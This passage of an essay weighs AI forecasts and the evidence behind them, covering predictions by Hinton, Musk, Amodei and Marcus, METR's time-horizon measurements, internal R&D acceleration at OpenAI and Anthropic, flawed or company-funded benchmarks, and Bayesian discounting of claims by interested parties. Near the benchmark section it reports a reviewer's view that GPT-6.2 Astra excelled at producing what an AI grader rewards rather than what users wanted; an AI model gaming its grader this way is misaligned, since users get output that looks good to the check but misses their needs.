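In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should therefore stop training them. The advice, which people often conflate with the forecast, was bad, as the growing number of radiologists shows. The forecast is harder to judge, because software can match doctors at finding particular diseases in images and still fail at the rest of the job. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading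 of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, pointed out that Hinton was working for Google when he made the forecast. But Google gained little from a shortage of radiologists, so Hinton's enthusiasm for his own method is a likelier explanation for the forecast.

Musk's forecasts are the clearest case of someone with a stake making a wrong prediction. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. His company xAI was raising money at the time and announced a $6 billion funding round the following month. The deadline passed without such a system. Marcus cited the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid online work, in which AI could do 2.5% of the work as of December 2025. In August 2026 Musk gave a new date, the end of 2027. The goal was 20 months away in his first forecast and 16 months away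 in his second.

Marcus also recalled that in 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and later moved the date to 2026. Musk has now postponed forecasts for two different products, which looks more like a habit of optimism than bad luck. That habit might come from temperament as much as from calculation, though, since he has put a great deal of his own money behind his predictions. He also hasn't always named an early date. In May 2022 he said only that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029.

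### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and might be "writing essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

The 90% forecast was therefore due to come true between June and September 2025. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic was the company best placed to fulfil the forecast, yet its share was apparently still below 90% eight months after the later deadline. The forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code by March 2026 had not come true either.

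Amodei disagrees with that verdict. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. This is hard to reconcile with the lower figure for the following May, unless the two count different things. A company might count every line Claude drafts, or only the lines that survive review, and a developer who tells Claude exactly what to write may feel she wrote it herself. Amodei also didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, his prediction was off by much more. Anthropic, which sells a coding tool, reported all of these figures itself.

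Marcus wrote at the time, in *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, that the forecast seemed "outright fanciful", and pointed out that Anthropic was advertising plenty of jobs for software engineers. Those advertisements don't contradict the forecast, which left the design to people. A rise from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months is also much closer to Amodei's forecast than to a fantasy. Amodei was wrong about the date but roughly right about what would happen. Somebody who had ignored him because of his shares would have been more surprised by 2026 than somebody who had believed him.

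Marcus also accused Amodei of quietly moving his dates for AGI. In August 2023 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that an AI that seemed like a well-educated human after an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". Marcus treated this as a forecast of AGI that had then slipped to 2026 or 2027. But Amodei had said only that it could happen, and he was describing a test of conversation that some chatbots could arguably pass by August 2026. Marcus's complaint that later interviewers never asked Amodei about the earlier forecast was more justified.

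### Forecasters who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes something close to the ideal test. Between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been equally accurate overall.

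Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to the scores that AI systems later achieved on three tests.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

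The specialists gave the actual results two to three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. They also had more reason to want AI to seem important, since their careers and grants depended on it. A reader who ignored the specialists and trusted the superforecasters, who had nothing to gain, would have been further from the truth. But the same advances in language models drove all three results, so they count as little more than one observation.

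Other forecasters made similar mistakes. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a group commissioned in 2021 underestimated the next year's progress so badly that the results fell at the far edge of what they had thought possible. They expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 2022, and it was 50.3%. They were a little too optimistic about one image recognition test, where they expected 70.4% and the best system reached 66.6%.

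Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and a result of 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. They expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the result was 72.6% after a correction.

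In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of them soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

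That miss is less dramatic than it looks because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. One lucky solution moves the score by almost seven points, and the forecast of 14% meant about two problems. The institute is right that the forecast was too low, but one score on such a small test can't show how many years off it was.

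Something similar happened in the spring 2026 survey. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Erdil admitted to errors in the same direction. In November 2023 he thought a leading AI laboratory might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in about ten years. By early 2025 he thought that could happen in 2028 or 2029. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. Barnett asked him why, if every piece of news shortened his timeline, he didn't shorten it all the way at once. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. The same question applies to anyone whose forecasts keep moving in one direction, including the experts and superforecasters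 on the institute's panel, who raised their estimates of AI's long-term impact between 2025 and 2026.

### Marcus's record

Gary Marcus has a stake in scepticism about AI because his newsletter criticises AI companies, but his forecasts for specific dates have mostly been right. In early 2024 he predicted that GPT-5 would either not come out that year or be disappointing, and OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. For 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive and that agents would be endlessly hyped but unreliable outside narrow uses. Karpathy said much the same about agents that October, though he changed his mind about coding agents in December, which suggests that the range of reliable uses was already growing.

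Most of these predictions are that something won't happen within a year, and such predictions usually come true whoever makes them. A person who predicted every January since 1957 that AGI would not arrive that year would have been right every time, without learning anything from it. To compare Marcus with Musk fairly, one would need a probability for each claim. A forecaster who said 95% when a careful outsider would have said 90% earns very little credit for being right.

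His broader judgements have been less accurate. The title of his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, is hard to defend, although language models do still make things up, as he complained in it. He was also too dismissive of Amodei's forecast about code. A better test will come at the end of 2027, when a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is settled. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks, which include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, and the money goes to charity.

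### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is easier to score than most forecasts because it contains many figures and dates. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate its own research by 2027. The authors presented this as close to the most likely course of events, though their median dates for AGI were somewhat later.

The project published its own grades in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. If that pace held, the scenario's AI that matches the best human programmers would arrive in roughly March 2028 instead of March 2027. This conversion is rough because the scenario assumes that progress speeds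 up as AI takes over more of the research.

The authors graded their own predictions, and they had a reason to be generous on the descriptive ones, which leave more room for judgement. The 65% is more believable because it went against them. It is also a fairly small error for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction. By comparison, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, and AI reached that score about five years early, though on a set of only 15 problems.

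### A hand-picked list

Simon, Hinton, Musk, Amodei, Marcus and the *AI 2027* team are six cases out of thousands, and none was chosen at random. People remember Simon and Hinton because they were so wrong. Journalists record what Musk and Amodei say because they are famous, and Tetlock's results suggest that famous forecasters are worse than average. Optimists' successes get less attention. In 1990, for instance, Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

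Within this list, the people with the largest financial stakes tended to predict dates that were too early, while many forecasters with little to gain predicted dates that were too late. But the groups were mostly answering different questions. Musk was predicting a machine smarter than any human, and the superforecasters were predicting scores on school-style tests. AI could easily have improved faster than expected on those tests but more slowly than expected across everything a human can do.

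A fair comparison would collect every dated prediction by, say, 50 executives and 50 academics over ten years, including the dull ones, and have people who don't know the speakers' names judge which came true. Marcus has asked newspapers to print the past record and financial interests of anyone whose AI forecast they report, and those records would supply much of the material. Until someone makes this comparison, a speaker's stake is a reason to look up their earlier forecasts, and the accuracy of those forecasts is better evidence than the stake itself.

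## What do measurements of AI systems show about the next few years?

Many well-known forecasts of fast AI progress, including *AI 2027*, draw on one measurement, an AI system's time horizon. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that asks the public for donations, measures this as the length of task the system can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In early 2023 the best model's time horizon was about four minutes. By late 2026 the best models had reached about a working week, and if the trend continues they would reach a working month in 2027. The trend is well documented for METR's own tasks, but the evidence connecting those tasks to an employee's month of work is much weaker.

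### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work on self-contained tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate.

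An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. α reflects how capable the agent is, and β sets how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so log₂(t) equals α/β. At the 80% horizon, the left side is about 1.39, so the task is shorter.

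For example, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. A curve through those two points reaches 99% at about four minutes. This estimate is rough, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. But it shows why Karpathy's nines matter so much. The length of task the model can handle falls from about two working days to about four minutes when its user needs it to succeed 99% of the time rather than half the time.

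A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish a task several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times start each task without knowing the project, as a freelancer would, and the project's own programmer might finish in a fraction of the time.

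| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. On the earlier set GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so changing the tasks alone changed its estimate by about two thirds of a doubling. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high. Anthropic gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *When AI builds itself*.

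Estimates of the doubling time vary more than the horizons do. Thomas Kwa and colleagues estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These three doubling times mean that the horizon grows about 3.3, 7 and 17 times a year, respectively. The shortest estimate covers the shortest period, so a few unusual models could easily shift it. In the table above, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or about once every four and a half months.

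In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Estimating the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50% requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and few such tasks were left for the best models. METR also knew least about the long tasks, since it had measured human times for only 5 of 31.

METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can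 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gave the doubling time as 3.6 months. Few people will spend a week on a test, so a horizon this long probably depends more on estimated human times than the 2025 figures did.

Outsiders can check much of this work. METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, though it keeps some tasks private so developers can't train on them. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed the public data for 26 AI systems. They proposed better estimates but did not challenge the exponential growth.

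### From a trend to a date

Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months at one doubling every four months, or about 24 months at one every seven. The table repeats the calculation from two other starting points. The 40-hour starting point is Faisal's working week, presumably at 50% success, dated from GPT-6 Astra's release.

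| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | 3.4 | 14 months, May 2027 | 24 months, March 2028 |
| 3 hours at 80%, March 2026 | 5.8 | 23 months, February 2028 | 41 months, August 2029 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | 8 months, May 2027 | 14 months, November 2027 |

At the faster rate, METR's March and September starting points for 50% success both lead to May 2027. Requiring 80% success adds about nine months. METR (2026) put the usual error in the horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. A factor of two is one doubling, which moves the date by four months at the faster rate. An error in the doubling time moves the date more, because it repeats with every doubling.

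The dates also depend on several assumptions:

- The horizon keeps growing at the same rate. METR's curve doesn't use release dates, so the exponential is a pattern in past models and nothing in the method predicts the next one.
- A doubling is equally hard at every length.
- The human times are right, even for tasks that nobody has been timed on.
- An agent that fails half or a fifth of the time is good enough.
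- Real work resembles METR's tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard by comparing the estimated difficulty of tasks for AI with how long they took people. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily at longer lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. It has little effect on the recent trend, a doubling every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, because both models were already past the easy range.

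The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar rate. Epoch AI calculates it from scores on many tests, using a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a pace of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

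A point on the index has no natural meaning, unlike an hour of work. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months. This is weaker support for METR's trend than it appears, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured. Anyone can rerun the open tests in Epoch AI's index on a public model, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun OpenAI's version.

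### Work that a program can't mark

METR can only test an agent on tasks whose results it can score, and it prefers tasks that a program can score automatically. AI developers also prefer such tasks because they improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check code and mathematics this way, but not the choice of a research direction, because its value may not be clear for a year. AI progress may therefore be fastest on the kind of task that METR finds easiest to measure.

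The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The researchers were judging designs for their own field, so their standard was presumably high. But designing good tests is part of AI research, and automating that research would speed up everything else. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and that understanding these abilities would take much more work.

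Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in other areas, but at different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

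If every area advances at one doubling every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap takes about 21 to 27 months to close, which is short compared with most AGI forecasts. Other data give some reason to expect the pattern to hold outside METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the same method to another benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and a single curve again fitted the results well from June 2023 to February 2026. But nobody has shown that judgement improves at the same rate as coding.

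Ege Erdil gave a reason to doubt it in his conversation with Barnett in early 2025. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power, counting improvements in both software and hardware, to get from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. People differ so much in chess ability that evolution evidently hardly selected for it. By contrast, nearly everyone can adapt a plan when something goes wrong or assemble furniture. Erdil inferred that evolution had heavily optimised these ordinary abilities, which would make them harder for a machine to match. Most jobs also require them.

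His example was a version of Claude that needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had read countless guides to the game. He saw no clear trend to extrapolate in such abilities. METR's tasks require some planning, and the horizon has grown from about one hour to about forty since he spoke, so at least part of his evidence is out of date. The failures on METR's tasks that require judgement suggest that part of his argument still holds.

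### What AI companies measure inside their own laboratories

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers use AI. In the November edition, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents working alone had succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These tasks are real assignments in a working laboratory, with the unclear instructions and broken tools that METR's tasks exclude.

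Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures, with the middle of each range as the typical task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely rises, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for a curve, and OpenAI warned that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

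Naam also calculated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI in October, after adjusting the company's figures upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He got about nine minutes from Google's similar chart. He calculated that the 80% horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart are about 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict, so the gap was widening.

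This is the best evidence against reading METR's dates as forecasts of when work will be automated. Starting from 16 minutes, an agent needs about 9.3 doublings to reach a working month. That would take until November 2029 at one doubling every four months, or until March 2032 at one every seven months. If the 80% horizon is growing more slowly than that, the date is later still. Naam attributes part of the gap to the way METR times people, since someone who knows a project well may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would account for only a little over three of the roughly five doublings in the gap.

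Success rates also varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The company said people remained central, and according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, its specialists said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people.

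OpenAI also tried to measure how much its researchers value the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. These figures are based on the list prices OpenAI charges customers, not on its own costs. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its members. OpenAI collected, paid for and published all of this data itself, and outsiders can't check it. The survey answers are weaker evidence than the success rates, which record what happened on particular tasks, because nobody had to make the trade.

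Estimates of how much AI speeds up development at Anthropic rose quickly in late 2026. In September, the company reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its development speed. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its later documentation for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7. Four METR researchers also examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff over 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated a speed-up of about 2 times.

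Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, METR found, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the increase to AI but called that figure very uncertain, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, which is less than a doubling. METR's result therefore supersedes Anthropic's September finding without flatly contradicting it.

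The estimate rose partly because METR saw models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz observed that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models rule out that explanation, but no outsider can test them.

METR said it might be wrong because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano concluded that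 faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both conclusions could be true, because a company can spend more on experiments and staff without its training runs growing any faster.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before METR published its report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers must trust its judgement of that evidence. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a critic of predictions of an AI "intelligence explosion" complained that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about such an explosion, also asked for far more concrete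 evidence.

METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for this kind of access, and Mother Jones pointed out that companies decide for themselves whom to let in. Anthropic also had a lot to gain, since the report appeared two weeks before the company went public. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected to find much acceleration. If METR's report is reliable, progress on well-defined tasks has probably sped up. The dates in the table above are based on a constant doubling time, so they are too late for the kind of tasks METR measures if AI caused the speed-up and continues to cause it.

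### More code, but not as much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Their result fits the old rule that speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code is 36% of the work on a release and everything else takes as long as before, making the coding 2.8 times as fast produces only 1.3 times as many releases.

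The authors are academic researchers, and anybody can count releases and downloads, so this measurement doesn't rely on a company's description of its own work. A 30% rise in releases would be remarkable for most tools, but it is far below 180%, and the flat downloads suggest that users wanted few of the extra releases. Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of its merged code also describes activity, and doesn't show how much better or sooner its products became.

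Experiments that time programmers with and without AI would help settle how large the gains are, but AI use has made these experiments harder to run. In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that developers were withholding some tasks from the experiments because they expected AI to speed them up, and that many now run several agents at once. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes it look less useful, and running several agents makes it hard to define the time spent on any one task.

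### Who pays for benchmarks

AI quickly overtook FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's hardest section, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared that the section could no longer distinguish the best models.

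OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and presented the model's FrontierMath score as a breakthrough. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Readers needed to know about the funding to judge the score, because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders could not verify that it kept it.

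In June 2026 Epoch AI published corrections to 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error in an answer key usually makes a correct solution count as wrong, so the early scores may have been too low and the rise somewhat exaggerated. OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. It audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

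Branford and Kraft argue that such flaws are not accidental. They suspect that companies keep overselling benchmark results for economic and political reasons, because the people who profit most from claims of human-like reasoning also claim to know the technology best. They cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition, and almost half came without any justification that the test measured it. They also cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks.

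The Llama 4 case rests on an admission by somebody who was senior at the company at the time, and it shows that at least one developer oversold its scores. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove, so their claim about motives is an inference from who profits. That inference alone can't show that AI has improved less than the scores suggest. A falling error rate on a fixed set of tasks is also a real result even if "reasoning" is vaguely defined, though the vagueness makes it harder to interpret.

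Measurements that the developers don't control answer the charge better. METR designs its own tasks, hires its own testers and releases its data, and two statisticians with no product to sell found the same growth in those data. These results make it very unlikely that companies invented the trend, but they give less assurance about any single score that a company announces at a launch.

Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem at launches than faked scores. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's November release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz wrote that the company's charts were "somewhat selected", as they always are. On most of them, OpenAI's models matched Anthropic's best scores at a far lower price. But he found that users' reactions were mostly negative, because the model solved very hard problems but often misunderstood what people wanted.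 He also thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user had in mind. Even if every score was accurate, the charts could give a poor idea of what the model is like to work with.

In early 2025 Erdil told Barnett that growth in AI companies' revenue was a more objective measure than scores in mathematics or programming contests, and had changed his mind more than those scores had. A developer can't raise its revenue by training on the test questions, and outsiders can now check Anthropic's sales in its published accounts. But a developer can increase sales for a while by charging less than its models cost to run. Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt a product, so it can rise for years after the models stop improving.

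## How much should a claim be discounted because its author gains from it?

Much of what the public hears about unreleased AI models comes from the companies that will sell them. Some readers mistakenly treat the speaker's confidence as evidence, like an investor who decides that AGI must be near because the head of an AI company keeps saying so. Others mistakenly reject a claim because the speaker profits from it. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin instead of its merits.

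In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis made fun of one way of dismissing claims, which he called Bulverism after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist presumes that an opponent is wrong and skips to explaining why he holds his view. "Amodei says powerful AI is coming because Anthropic needs investors" is Bulverism unless it comes with a reason to think that powerful AI isn't coming. It also shows only that Amodei could have had a motive, not that the motive affected what he said.

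An author's stake in a claim matters when the claim depends on the author's word. If a company releases a model that anyone can test, the tests show what it can do, and the founder's shares are irrelevant. But if she says that a model nobody else has seen can do astonishing things, listeners have only her word, so they need to know how often people in her position say such things when they aren't true.

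### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns that question into arithmetic. In its odds form, it says:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim made if true) / P(claim made if false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a listener starts with even odds, or 50%, that a company's unreleased model can do a month of an engineer's work. The founder would announce this with probability 0.9 if it were true and, because she is raising money, 0.6 if it were false. Her announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so it moves even odds to 3 to 2, or 60%. A tester with no stake is more cautious and would report the ability with probability 0.7 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. The tester's report is 7 times as likely if the ability is real, so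 it moves even odds to 7 to 1, or about 88%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the listener observes | If true | If false | Ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| The tester reports it | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% | 44% |
| The founder has the chance but doesn't make the claim | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% | 3% |
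| The tester looks but doesn't report it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 25% | 4% |

The founder's claim raises the listener's estimate only from 50% to 60%, but her failure to make it lowers the estimate to 20%. People who gain from optimism are more informative when they pass up a chance to be optimistic than when they take it.

An incentive to make a claim pushes the ratio towards 1. One way to get the founder's numbers is to suppose that half the time she would make the claim whatever the facts were, and that otherwise she gives her honest opinion, which favours the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. She then makes the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. If she made the claim regardless of the facts 90% of the time, these probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.92, the ratio would be about 1.07, and the listener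 would end at 52%. If she always made it, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would learn nothing from it.

Pressure alone, however strong, can't take this ratio below 1, so it can't turn her claim into evidence that the opposite is true. That would happen only if she were more likely to make the claim when it was false. This is possible, since a founder might simply show a product that works but talk about the future when it has stalled. But a listener would need evidence that founders behave this way, and having a motive isn't enough.

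The ratio also depends on how much the speaker knows. Suppose the founder would believe the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. Even if she made the claim half the time whatever she believed, her ratio would be about 1.9. A bystander with no stake and little knowledge, who would agree with the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.45 if it were false, has a ratio of about 1.3. The founder's claim is therefore stronger evidence than the bystander's, despite her stake. Similarly, in the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists with careers in the field gave more probability to the actual progress on AI tests than superforecasters did.

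### Ten founders are not ten witnesses

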